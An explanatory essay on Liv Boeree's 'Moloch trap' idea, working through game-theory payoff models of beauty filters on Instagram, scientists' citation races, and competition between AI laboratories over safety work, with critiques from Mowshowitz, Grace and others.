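# Liv Boeree's account of the AI race as a Moloch trap

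## The podcast episode and what Boeree means by Moloch

"Moloch" is a nickname for incentives that push competitors into choices that leave them all worse off. Liv Boeree, a British science communicator, has made films and given many interviews about it, and she considers the race between AI companies one of its effects. She trained in astrophysics and then became one of Britain's most successful poker players, winning a European Poker Tour championship and a World Series of Poker bracelet, according to *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), the podcaster Spencer Greenberg's interview with her for Clearer Thinking. She now works on reducing catastrophic risks, especially those from AI.

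The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the podcast episode *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* on 16 March 2023. Gus Docker hosts the podcast. After an introduction, the chapters are "What is Moloch?" (a little over two minutes), beauty filters (nearly six minutes), science citations, resisting Moloch, new institutions, "Moloch and WinWin", changing systems, artificial intelligence, and "AI acceleration". The artificial intelligence chapter starts after thirty-three minutes, when Boeree has already applied the idea of Moloch to social media and science, so the episode presents AI as one more example.

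The Institute has not published a transcript, so this section relies on four of Boeree's other interviews about the same idea. The earliest is the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Liv Boeree* (2022), from 24 August. The Institute released a second interview with her, *Liv Boeree on Poker, GPT-4, and the Future of AI* (2023), on 23 March, and Greenberg's followed on 2 November. Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition* is undated.

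### Where the name comes from

Ken Mogi's *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom* describes the original Moloch as a god of the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children. In Boeree's retelling, the worshippers were a war-obsessed cult who gave up what they loved most because they believed it would win them wars. The modern meaning depends on that motive, since the sacrifice is supposed to bring an advantage over rivals.

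In his poem "Howl" (1956), Allen Ginsberg made Moloch a figure for modern civilisation, a monster made of armies, money and skyscraper windows. The blogger Scott Alexander took the name from Ginsberg in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), where he reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps an arrangement going when nearly everybody hates it. In his account, nobody does, and the arrangement persists because each person responds sensibly to what the others are doing. Alexander calls such situations "multipolar traps", and Boeree calls them Moloch traps.

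In Alexander's account, competitors are all trying to get more of one thing, such as profit. One of them discovers that it can get a little more by giving up something else, such as clean water or decent wages. Those who make this trade pull ahead, and the others have to copy them or drop out. Once everyone has made it, nobody is ahead, but what they gave up is gone, and they face the same choice about something else. One of his examples is an overcrowded island of rats who used to make art. A few rats stop and spend the time looking for food. Slightly more of their young survive, and some generations later no rat makes art. "Competitive erosion" is a convenient name for this gradual loss.

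Boeree gave a milder illustration on Hear This Idea. At a seated concert, some people near the front stand up to see better, so the people behind them have to stand as well, and soon the whole stadium is standing. Everyone's view is about the same as before, but their legs hurt, and it is too loud for anyone to organise getting everyone to sit down again.

### The trap as a game

Boeree told Greenberg that the simplest Moloch trap is the prisoner's dilemma. Police separate two suspects and press each to inform on the other. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Game theorists call the selfish move "defecting". Boeree adds that the two play only once, which matters because people who expect to meet again can punish a defector next time.

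The outcome in which both inform is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own move. Boeree knows these equilibria from poker. She explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that professionals study equilibrium strategies because the closer they play to them, the harder they are to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, every player can make the correct move and still end up in an equilibrium they would all like to escape.

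She says Moloch usually involves many players, and borrows an example from Alexander in which fish farmers share a lake and each can run a costly filter or quietly switch it off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten farms, a filter costs its owner 3 a month, and every farm without a filter costs each farm on the lake 1 a month. A farmer who switches off his filter saves 3 and loses 1, whatever the other nine do, so he switches it off. If all ten do this, each saves 3 and loses 10. More generally, with *n* farms, a filter that costs *c*, and damage *d* to each farm from each polluter, the trap exists whenever *c* is larger than *d* but smaller than *n* × *d*. With only two farms on this lake there would be no trap, because each filter would cost 3 and prevent only 2 in total damage.

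Boeree's usual large-scale example is the military arms race. Each country spends more of its national income on weapons because it would be vulnerable if its enemies did so and it did not. Its enemies reason the same way, so they all end up with less to spend on their citizens. She thinks they would agree to stop if they could coordinate.

A Moloch trap doesn't require bad people. Greenberg asked whether a serial killer would fall outside the idea, and Boeree agreed that he would, because Moloch is about people who play more or less within the rules of a badly designed game. She also prefers to keep the word for situations with many competitors, although she has heard others apply it to dictatorship, as the result of a ruthless enough competition for power. But she says a trap often starts only because a few people are selfish enough to make the first bad move, after which the rest find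 it hard not to follow.

### When competition is healthy

Boeree likes competition and credits it with much of human progress. One of her examples is the search for the Higgs boson at CERN, where rival teams tried to be first and then checked each other's results. She told Greenberg that competition is healthy when each player's rewards align with the good of the whole, and becomes a trap when they don't. By that standard, social media companies' race to build the most addictive platform is unhealthy, but competing for users by explaining difficult subjects well would be healthy.

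The test needs some measure of "the good of the whole", and Boeree admits she does not have one. She says moral philosophy is needed here, and that in the meantime most people can tell a good outcome from a bad one. That seems right for addictive apps and arms races, but it will be less useful where people disagree about whether an outcome is good.

She also uses game theory terms more broadly than game theorists do. Chess is a zero-sum game, since one player's win is the other's loss, but the players may also learn something or become friends. These effects are close to what economists call externalities, costs or benefits that fall on people who did not choose the action. Boeree includes them in the total, so she calls a friendly game of chess positive-sum. She knows this annoys game theorists, which is one reason she prefers to say "healthy" and "unhealthy".

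The Olympics are Boeree's favourite healthy competition. The number of medals is fixed, so athletes win them at each other's expense, but billions of people enjoy watching and the Games bring countries together. Greenberg raised the example of doping. Every athlete would probably be better off in a clean sport, but each has a reason to cheat. Boeree agreed at once and said cheating was almost inevitable with so many competitors and such a prestigious prize.

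Greenberg then imagined two other worlds, one in which the testers catch nearly everybody and punish them heavily, and another in which the drugs are too dangerous or too expensive to bother with. Neither would have a doping problem, although the medals and the athletes' ambitions would be the same. Whether the Olympics are "healthy" therefore depends on how punishing, dangerous or expensive cheating is and how often cheats get away with it, so a competition can become unhealthy when the drugs improve faster than the tests.

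In the same exchange, Boeree describes what contributes to a trap. Large rewards and low penalties are the obvious factors. Poor information contributes by creating suspicion, because an athlete who believes that the race is already unfair finds it easier to justify cheating. If each of thirty opponents has only a 5 percent chance of doping, she says, it is very likely that at least one of them is. (If the chances are independent, the figure is about 79 percent.) Having many competitors makes this worse, and it also makes any agreement harder to reach and police. The last factor is the lack of an overseer who could coordinate everyone. The Olympics have an overseer as well as national committees and still struggle, which Boeree attributes to the number of people involved. Greenberg suggested adding ways for competitors to prove in advance that they will not cheat. Boeree counted this as coordination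 too, and said that coordination need not come from a central body.

### Objections to the idea

Boeree treats "tragedy of the commons", "coordination problem", "social dilemma" and "arms race" as near-synonyms under the heading of Moloch, but they can be different games that need different solutions. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player defects even when certain that the others will cooperate, so reassurance doesn't help unless the payoffs change. In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if sure that the others will, and defects only out of fear, so credible inspections may be enough. An arms race can be either. A government bent on conquest will arm whatever its neighbours do, while a frightened government would gladly stop if it could verify that they had stopped. Boeree's description of the Cold War, in which neither side wanted the weapons and each had to answer a real threat,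 sounds like an assurance game. Olympic doping probably involves both athletes who would dope whatever their rivals did and athletes who dope only because they fear their rivals will.

The Moloch label also doesn't distinguish harm to the competitors from harm to other people. In the fish-farm case, the polluters themselves end up poorer, so they have good reason to welcome a rule that binds them all. Social media companies may profit greatly from an addictive product that harms their users, so they have good reason to lobby against such a rule. Both cases fail Boeree's alignment test, but the competitors are trapped only in the fish-farm case.

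Boeree defends the single name on practical grounds. She told Greenberg that it gives people something to point at, like the final boss in a video game. On Hear This Idea she said that she does not think Moloch is a real demon or has any agency, but that people remember things through stories, and stories need a villain. She agreed when the host remarked that this villain has no head to cut off. This is a good reason to use the name to get people to notice that they are in a trap, but the name does not help them choose a remedy. Someone who knows only the name may demand penalties where inspections would have been enough, or trust a promise that only penalties could enforce. Boeree does concede that traps vary in severity. She says a country facing a nuclear rival has its hands tied in a way that an influencer deciding whether to use a beauty filter does not.

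The other objection accepts that the mechanism exists but denies that it usually prevails. Boeree told Greenberg that Moloch is "arguably" the source of the world's biggest problems, including climate change and deforestation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) is a reply to Alexander, but it also applies to her claim. Mowshowitz argues that the gloomy conclusion assumes near-perfect competition, with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and full information, which leaves no one enough slack to act decently. Few real situations are like that. He goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that most turn out better than the theory predicts. People who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly often cooperate, employers often pay more than the minimum wage, and local governments pass many rules that businesses dislike.

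His point about arms races challenges Boeree's main example. Most countries keep military spending at a modest share of their economies, and the United States complained for years that its allies spent too little. A defender could answer that allies who let others pay for their defence are in a collective trap of their own. But then overspending and underspending on defence both count as Moloch, and it becomes hard to say what the idea rules out.

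Part of the disagreement is about time. Alexander had already listed several things that hold the process back, such as spare resources and competitors' frequent need to offer something people want. He expects most of them to fail as technology improves, and puts his long-term hope in coordination. Mowshowitz is writing about the present, and points out that a great deal of value has survived. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects instead that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that niceness could win if they were only 95 percent selfish.

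Boeree is closer to these critics than her talk of a monster suggests. She thinks people are cooperative by default, and that early human groups did well because they threw out members who took more than their share. On Hear This Idea, she said this immune response was good enough before technology became so powerful, but she worries that a single ruthless actor can now do much more damage. Even if a defector can do more harm, that does not show that competition has become more intense, which Alexander's mechanism requires.

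So the idea is sound as a description of a pressure that exists in many places but is usually contained by habits, rules and spare resources. Anyone who calls a particular competition a Moloch trap has to show that the pressure there is strong enough to overcome these defences. Mowshowitz makes one exception to his optimism. He thinks the usual defences would fail against artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) or any other extremely strong optimiser. This exception is about what such a machine might do once it exists, and it doesn't settle how hard the companies trying to build it compete.

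## Beauty filters as the model case

Beauty filters smooth the skin and reshape the face in a photo with one tap. Boeree told the Lex Fridman Podcast that she chose them for a film about Moloch because she wanted to start with something small. She had noticed their effect on herself while trying to build a following on Instagram. She would upload a photo she liked, try one of the app's free filters on it, then look back at the original and find she no longer liked it.

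She told Clearer Thinking that this was plainly bad for her mental health. But more attractive pictures get more likes, and likes bring followers, so anyone who wants to become an influencer has a reason to use what she calls "beauty weapons". She believes that if everyone could have met at the start and seen where this was leading, the vast majority would have refused to use the filters, for their followers' sake as well as their own. Once a few people had started, it was hard for others not to join in. Boeree has since given up on growing her account.

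### The trap in numbers

A two-player game, with invented numbers that are not Boeree's, shows how the parts of the story fit together. Ana and Bea are aspiring influencers competing for the same audience. If neither uses a filter, each gets 10 points. Filtering moves 4 points of attention from the rival to the user, who loses 2 in self-image. If only Ana filters, she gets 10 + 4 − 2 = 12 and Bea gets 10 − 4 = 6. If both filter, the attention gains cancel out and each gets 10 − 2 = 8. In the table, Ana's payoff comes first.

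| | Bea doesn't filter | Bea filters |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana doesn't filter** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **Ana filters** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

Ana is 2 better off if she filters, whatever Bea does, and Bea is in the same position. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma, in which both filter and get 8 each, though they would have got 10 each if neither had filtered.

More generally, if filtering takes *t* units of attention from the rival and harms the user's self-image by *s*, filtering is each player's better choice whenever *t* is larger than *s*. Both players then end up *s* worse off than they would be without filters. A moderately harmful filter can do more damage than a terrible one, because players avoid the terrible one. When *s* is 3.5, each player ends up with 6.5, but when *s* is above 4, nobody filters and each has 10.

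A penalty of more than 2 on filtering also removes the trap. With a penalty of 3, someone who filters alone gets 9, less than she gets by leaving her photos unfiltered. If the platform catches only one in four users who filter, the penalty has to be above 8 to work. The platform could instead show filtered photos to fewer people, so that filtering takes less than 2 units of attention from the rival.

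All this assumes a fixed audience. If Ana and Bea both used filters and their photos attracted new viewers worth 3 to each of them, they would each get 11 and have no reason to regret the filters.

### Do filters win attention?

Filters make faces more attractive to other people. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, applied a popular filter to photos of 462 people and asked 2,748 participants to rate the originals and the filtered versions. Each participant rated ten photos and never saw the same person both with and without the filter. The typical attractiveness rating rose for 96.1 percent of the faces and fell for none. The average rating rose from 3.57 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Participants also judged the filtered faces to be more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy.

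The least attractive faces gained the most, so the filter also narrowed the differences between people. About 17 percent of the original faces scored 5 or higher, compared with about 75 percent of the filtered ones. If everyone else used a filter, an average face without one would therefore be in the bottom quarter. This fits Boeree's claim that it is hard to resist using one once others have started.

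Audience expectations can make holding out even harder. Fortune (2023) compared beauty filters to autotune, software that corrects a singer's pitch. Listeners got used to perfect pitch, so singers now have to deliver it, and many think their natural voices are not good enough. Singers have also become harder to tell apart.

However, Gulati and colleagues measured ratings, not likes or followers. Their participants had to look at every face and did not know that half the photos were filtered. Instagram users can scroll past a photo and may discount one that looks edited. Boeree's claim about likes is plausible, but it rests on her own experience.

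For some people, filtering may also lose more attention than it gains. Communications of the ACM interviewed a hair stylist who does not use filters on posts about her clients' hair, because she considers it cheating and wants people to have reasonable expectations when they come to her. An influencer whose followers will never meet her has less reason to worry about disappointing them.

### Do filters harm the people who use them?

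The study closest to Boeree's story is Tiggemann, Anderberg and Brown's *Uploading your best self* (2020). They asked 130 women aged 18 to 30 to take a selfie on an iPad and gave them ten minutes to edit it. Afterwards the women were in a worse mood and less satisfied with their faces than before, and dissatisfaction rose most among those who edited most. Yet they liked the edited selfie much better than the original, according to Flinders University's *Editing selfies is counter productive* (2020). Boeree noticed something very similar in herself.

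But every woman in the study both took a selfie and edited it. Some of the harm may come from spending several minutes looking at one's own face, and women who were already becoming unhappy with the photo may have edited it more.

*Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a newer experiment with a better comparison group. Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz divided 187 adults into three groups. One group used a face-slimming filter on themselves, another watched a video of someone else using it, and the third used a filter that only changed the colours. Those who had slimmed their own faces compared themselves with the altered image more often, felt worse about themselves and had a stronger desire to lose weight. Since the colour-filter group had also looked at themselves, looking alone can't explain the difference. But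 the experiment measured only the immediate effects of a single use, so it can't show whether the harm lasts.

It is less clear why the original photo disappoints. People may feel dishonest. In a survey reported by PsyPost (2020), women who manipulated their photos had more depressive symptoms, apparently because they felt they were presenting a deceptive self. Or people's eyes may adapt to edited photos. In *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026) showed people strongly blurred or sharpened photos of celebrities. When participants then had to pick out an unedited photo, their choices leaned towards the kind of editing they had just seen. A normal face may therefore look too sharp after a smoothed one. But the participants did not judge their own faces or anyone's attractiveness, and the study found no substantial evidence of a lasting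 change in memory for faces.

The harm may also make people use filters more. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, surveyed 339 young Chinese women twice, six months apart. Those who were more anxious about their appearance in the first survey used filters more in the second, even after accounting for their earlier use. Filter use also predicted later anxiety, at least as strongly. A third factor, such as a general tendency to worry, could still drive both.

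If the loop is real, the two-player game is too optimistic about whether people will stop filtering. In the game, they stop once it harms their self-image enough. Real users who feel worse about their faces may want the filter more, so the harm could keep growing without making them stop.

### Followers, and people who like filters

The payoff table also leaves out the harm to followers, which is an externality. In Tiggemann and colleagues' experiment, looking at Instagram photos of thin women worsened participants' mood and made them less satisfied with their bodies and faces, before they had edited anything. *The longitudinal associations between appearance-focused social network site use and body dissatisfaction* (2026) followed college students for a year and found that those whose social media use focused more on appearance were later less satisfied with their bodies. Neither study isolated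 the effect of filters, because thin or attractive people can post unedited photos.

Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz found that watching someone else use the slimming filter had some of the same effects as using it, but weaker ones. However, an influencer may have thousands of followers, so a small effect on each could add up to more than the harm to her.

Filters don't harm everyone, and some people enjoy them. For *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026) searched for research on filters and digital avatars and found only eight studies that met their criteria. The harm was concentrated in images that idealise the user. In one study of 536 people who used filters, those who wanted to look ideal accepted themselves less, while those who wanted to look completely different accepted themselves more and were in a better mood. Another study linked beauty filters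 to body dissatisfaction but found no such link for "goofy" ones. These are mostly correlations, and people who are comfortable with their looks may be more willing to use goofy filters.

Users who enjoy beauty filters would not be in a trap. Suppose that filtering gives Ana and Bea 1 unit of pleasure each instead of making them 2 units worse off, but leaves each one's followers 3 units worse off in total. Both now get 11 when they filter, and neither wants to stop, while their followers lose 6. Like the companies that profit from addictive platforms, they would oppose a rule against filters, although their followers lose more than the two of them gain.

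It therefore matters a great deal whether Boeree is right that most users would prefer a world without filters. In a survey Reynolds cites, about 90 percent of young women said they use filters or edit their photos before posting. Use could be this common because women are caught in a trap or simply because they like the results. Boeree thinks most women would say that filters don't make them feel better about themselves, and the experiments suggest that many would be right. But a woman can feel worse after filtering and still not want everyone to lose the option. A survey asking users whether they would give up filters if everyone else did too would test for the trap more directly than any study of mood.

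### What platforms and lawmakers have done

Since July 2022, Norway has required advertisers and paid influencers to label advertisements in which they have altered a person's body shape, size or skin. In November 2024, TikTok announced that it would bar users under 18 from some effects that change their appearance, but not from obviously jokey ones such as animal ears. In January 2025, Meta removed outside developers' effects, including many beauty filters, from Instagram and Facebook but kept its own. Meta presented this as a decision about where to invest, not as a way to protect users' self-image.

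Meta's decision came closest to the joint refusal that Boeree imagines, since it removed many filters for everyone at once. But users can still edit a photo in another app before they upload it. TikTok users can do the same, and TikTok's age limit also depends on knowing how old users are. Neither measure changes the reward for looking better than one's rivals, so some people will look for a substitute.

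The Norwegian rule lets people edit their pictures, but it could reduce the reward for doing so if viewers are less impressed by labelled pictures. However, it covers only advertising, and someone still trying to build a following, as Boeree was, may not have any advertisements to label.

It is unclear whether any of these measures has reduced filtering, and there is some reason to doubt that information is enough. Ma and colleagues tested whether media literacy, the ability to assess media critically, weakens the link between fear of other people's judgement and filter use. They found no reliable sign that it does, and in an exploratory analysis the link was stronger among the more media-literate women. That would make sense in a trap, because a woman who knows that everyone else's photos are filtered also knows that she is competing against filtered photos.

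### Scientists competing for citations

After beauty filters, the podcast episode spends about five minutes on science citations, according to the Future of Life Institute's chapter list. Universities and funders often count citations when they decide whom to hire or support. Boeree had already said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that reducing a complex competition to a few small metrics, such as likes, is a sure way to start a race to the bottom. She had seen something similar during her physics degree, when she learned to cram and please examiners, and she doubts how much lasting knowledge this gave her.

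A scientist who wants more citations can choose fashionable topics, exaggerate results or split one study into several papers. This takes time away from slower work, such as checking other people's findings or publishing an experiment that found nothing. If rivals chase citations this way, a careful scientist may lose a job to someone with more papers and citations.

But scientists are also rewarded with recognition, money and the thrill of discovery, according to Nullius in Verba's *Incitamenta* (2026), a podcast episode about incentives in science. And citations sometimes go to people who expose the problem. John Ioannidis, one of the world's most-cited scientists, is best known for a paper arguing that most published research findings are false, as Capitalisn't's *How Profit and Politics Hijacked Scientific Inquiry* notes. A paper can attract citations because it is useful or right, so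 citation counts are flawed but still informative.

The citation race also differs from the filter game in who gets hurt. An influencer who edits her face immediately suffers some of the harm herself. A scientist who exaggerates a result may feel no worse for it, but the exaggeration harms everyone who later relies on the paper, including patients and other scientists. In this respect the citation race is more like the polluted lake in the fish-farm example, because all the competitors depend on the research literature that they are making less reliable. Other scientists can also repeat an experiment and show that the result was wrong, a check that doesn't exist for edited selfies. But checking takes time and may earn few citations, so the same competition that produces unreliable papers also discourages people from correcting them.

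## From beauty filters to AI laboratories

Boeree thinks the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the AI laboratories, are in much the same position as influencers with beauty filters. Her interviews from 2023 and 2024 contain an argument with four premises:

1. The prize for leading in AI is very large.
2. More laboratories have started competing for it.
3. Time and money spent on safety slow a laboratory down.
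4. Much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people outside the laboratories.

She concludes that laboratories put less and less into safety, although nobody wants this. It would be a case of competitive erosion.

Boeree told Clearer Thinking that Google DeepMind was once alone in the field, until OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined in. On Eric Topol's podcast Ground Truths, in January 2024, she described the dilemma of a well-meaning chief executive who wants to put safety first but suspects that rivals won't. If the company goes slowly, rivals will deploy powerful systems first, so it has to speed up. Boeree said that "slow boring stuff like safety checks" suffers as a result.

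The premise that safety slows a laboratory down is only partly true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model better behaved and more useful, so laboratories have a commercial reason to do it. The premise fits testing better, because a test that finds nothing wrong only delays the release.

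The size of the prize depends on how long a lead lasts. An article in Lawfare argues that a race needs a finish line, which AI competition lacks, and that rivals quickly copy each other's advances. If so, the winner gets a few profitable months and then has to compete again. Those months are still worth a lot of money, but they are a weaker reason to gamble with safety than permanent dominance would be.

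### The failure she fears

Boeree recorded her second Future of Life Institute interview the day after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4. When Gus Docker asked whether an arms race explained why companies were releasing models early, she said it was "almost entirely the explanation". She complained that OpenAI was releasing models earlier and earlier, although the models were not fully aligned (they did not reliably do what people want) and nobody really understood them. She made an exception for DeepMind, whose conduct had impressed her so far.

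She listed familiar harms made worse, such as scam emails tailored to each victim, and slower ones, such as people losing the ability to think through an argument because a machine writes it for them. She worries most that powerful models will have effects nobody predicted, and that people will not be able to control them or "turn back the clock" before they do enormous damage.

The recent leak of Meta's LLaMA weights showed one way a release can become irreversible. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Docker pointed out that training such a model costs millions of dollars, but the finished weights fit on a laptop. Nobody can recall every copy of a leaked model the way Instagram can withdraw a beauty filter.

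Boeree told Topol that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within days. This is good evidence that testing is hard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends her worry to governments, arguing that at most one country could win a race to superintelligence and that all of humanity could lose control of the result.

### Are the leaders trapped?

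Boeree has some sympathy for the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft, who have to justify the capital they have raised. But in the second Institute interview she said they were "choosing to trap themselves". In her view, they would keep the money, fame and admiration if things went well, while pushing the risks onto everyone else, which she called arguably one of the most reprehensible things anyone could do.

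This seems to conflict with her usual point that a Moloch trap doesn't require bad people. Both can be true if they concern different decisions. Nobody had to start or fund a company that races to build powerful AI, but once its leaders have taken investors' money, slowing down becomes much harder. Incentives may therefore explain an early release without excusing the decision to enter the race.

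She also blames the temperament of AI leaders. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Boeree told Topol that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning to play poker ruthlessly. She thinks this attitude suits a game that everyone has chosen to play and that harms few outsiders, but is wrong for building powerful AI. She added that even perfectly enlightened leaders would face the dilemma.

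It is uncertain how much freedom AI leaders have to refuse to race. When Boeree posted her TED talk about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory replied that leaders who refused might get fired. Boeree told Greenberg that she had gained followers by taking a stand against beauty filters, but a chief executive who takes a stand against racing may lose the job to someone who will race.

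Her charge about pushing risks onto others also depends on the kind of disaster. A wave of scams would mostly hurt people outside the company, which could still profit. If a laboratory lost control of an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, its leaders would be among the victims. That gives them a selfish reason to be careful, but it may not be strong enough if they think the disaster is unlikely.

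### A race between two laboratories

An example with invented numbers, which are not Boeree's, shows how much depends on that belief. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, or both cut safety work, each wins half the time. If only one cuts safety, it wins 80 percent of the time. The winner gets the whole prize unless it cut safety and causes a disaster, which happens with probability *d* and leaves it with nothing.

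If only one laboratory cuts safety, it can therefore expect 80 × (1 − *d*), while its rival can expect 20. If both cut safety, each can expect 50 × (1 − *d*).

| Chance of disaster (*d*) | Both careful | Only one cuts safety | Both cut safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 each | 64 for the one that cuts, 20 for the other | 40 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 50 each | 40 for the one that cuts, 20 for the other | 25 each | Assurance game |
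| 0.8 | 50 each | 16 for the one that cuts, 20 for the other | 10 each | Care always pays |

When *d* is 0.2, each laboratory does better by cutting safety whatever the other does, just as Ana and Bea did by filtering their photos. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at *d* = 0.375. When *d* is 0.5, each laboratory does better by cutting safety only if the other cuts it too, so each would be careful if it could be sure the other would be. There is no trap when *d* is above 0.6.

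A moderate danger therefore produces more disasters than an extreme one. If *d* is just under 0.375, both laboratories cut safety and the chance of disaster is more than a third. If *d* is 0.8 and the laboratories know it, neither cuts safety and there is no disaster.

But the laboratories may not know *d*, and they may disagree about it. Suppose one believes *d* is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.5. The optimist cuts safety, and the pessimist, expecting this, cuts it too because 25 is better than 20, even though it believes a disaster is as likely as not. Boeree says a trap often starts with a few selfish people, but this one can start with a single laboratory that sincerely believes the risk is low.

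The table also leaves out everyone outside the two laboratories. If these outsiders would lose 1,000 in a disaster and *d* is 0.2, the average loss from cutting safety is 10 for each laboratory and 200 for outsiders. The laboratories would gain from an agreement to be careful, but outsiders would gain ten times as much as both laboratories together.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a more general model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

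A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely in those cases, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

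With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because differences in ability then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

This mostly supports Boeree's worry about new entrants. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

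In the model, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all capabilities than for each to know only its own, but it is always safest if no team knows any.

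Boeree's claim that poor information feeds traps doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it concerns a different kind of information. She was talking about athletes who suspect their rivals of doping, so her claim is about what rivals are doing, whereas Armstrong and colleagues were studying how capable they are. In the two-laboratory example with *d* = 0.5, a laboratory that can see its rival being careful has no reason to cut safety, but it might panic if it learned instead that its rival was about to finish.

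In practice, it is hard for a laboratory to share safety information without revealing its capabilities, because an inspector who checks its safety tests will also learn what its models can do. Hiding capabilities has a drawback too, because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Boeree recognized part of this difficulty when she wondered aloud to Greenberg whether cheap surveillance would make a nuclear standoff more or less volatile by giving everyone near-perfect information about their opponents.

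The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real laboratories don't, and better information about the danger could help a great deal. In the two-laboratory example, evidence that convinced both laboratories that *d* was 0.8 rather than 0.2 would remove the trap without any agreement between them.

### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people call AI an arms race without checking the payoffs. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she describes a game, the forerunner of the two-laboratory example, in which each side has 10 units to lose and building AI costs 1. A side that builds alone takes everything the other has, but if either side builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose everything. Building alone is worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if neither side builds. If the other side is building,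 joining in is worth −6 on average and abstaining is worth −10, so each side does best by doing what the other does.

In another of Grace's models, rivals can use each other's safety research. In one version, the rival puts all its effort into speed, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a side that works only on safety has no chance of finishing first, but half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. That side's best choice is to put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace does not think her models are very good, but she considers them better than the intuitions that lead people to race.

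Her friends answered that even a small chance of a good outcome may justify racing if the other side has worse values and will build the technology anyway. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a similar point about Washington and Beijing. It places them in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. The two-laboratory example can include this fear if each laboratory counts being beaten as a loss of 100, however the rival's project turns out. Then, even at *d* = 0.8, a laboratory whose rival cuts safety does better to cut it too (−40 instead of −60). But this result requires the laboratory to consider defeat worse than causing a disaster itself.

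That attitude makes sense only if the winner gains lasting power over the loser. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggests this could happen if AI improved itself so quickly that a six-month lead became decisive, though the post expresses doubt that current methods would lead there. It adds that if someone learned how to align AI, people would want the companies that cared about alignment to win. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers.

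In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace concedes that her point is hard to get across when the companies say they are racing and are plainly going fast. She doesn't dispute either fact, but she denies that going fast is clearly good for the companies, even in selfish terms. If she is right, some laboratories are making a mistake. Boeree's account tends to overlook this possibility because it starts from the assumption that players respond correctly to bad incentives.

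Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to build artificial general intelligence. They wrote that its government wanted to spread AI through the economy, and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In their view, the race was between American companies, which used the threat of China to argue against regulation.

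*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, develops the case. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence, but their companies had far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The article also warns, quoting Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the story of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the story could increase enmity and therefore the risk each side is willing to take.

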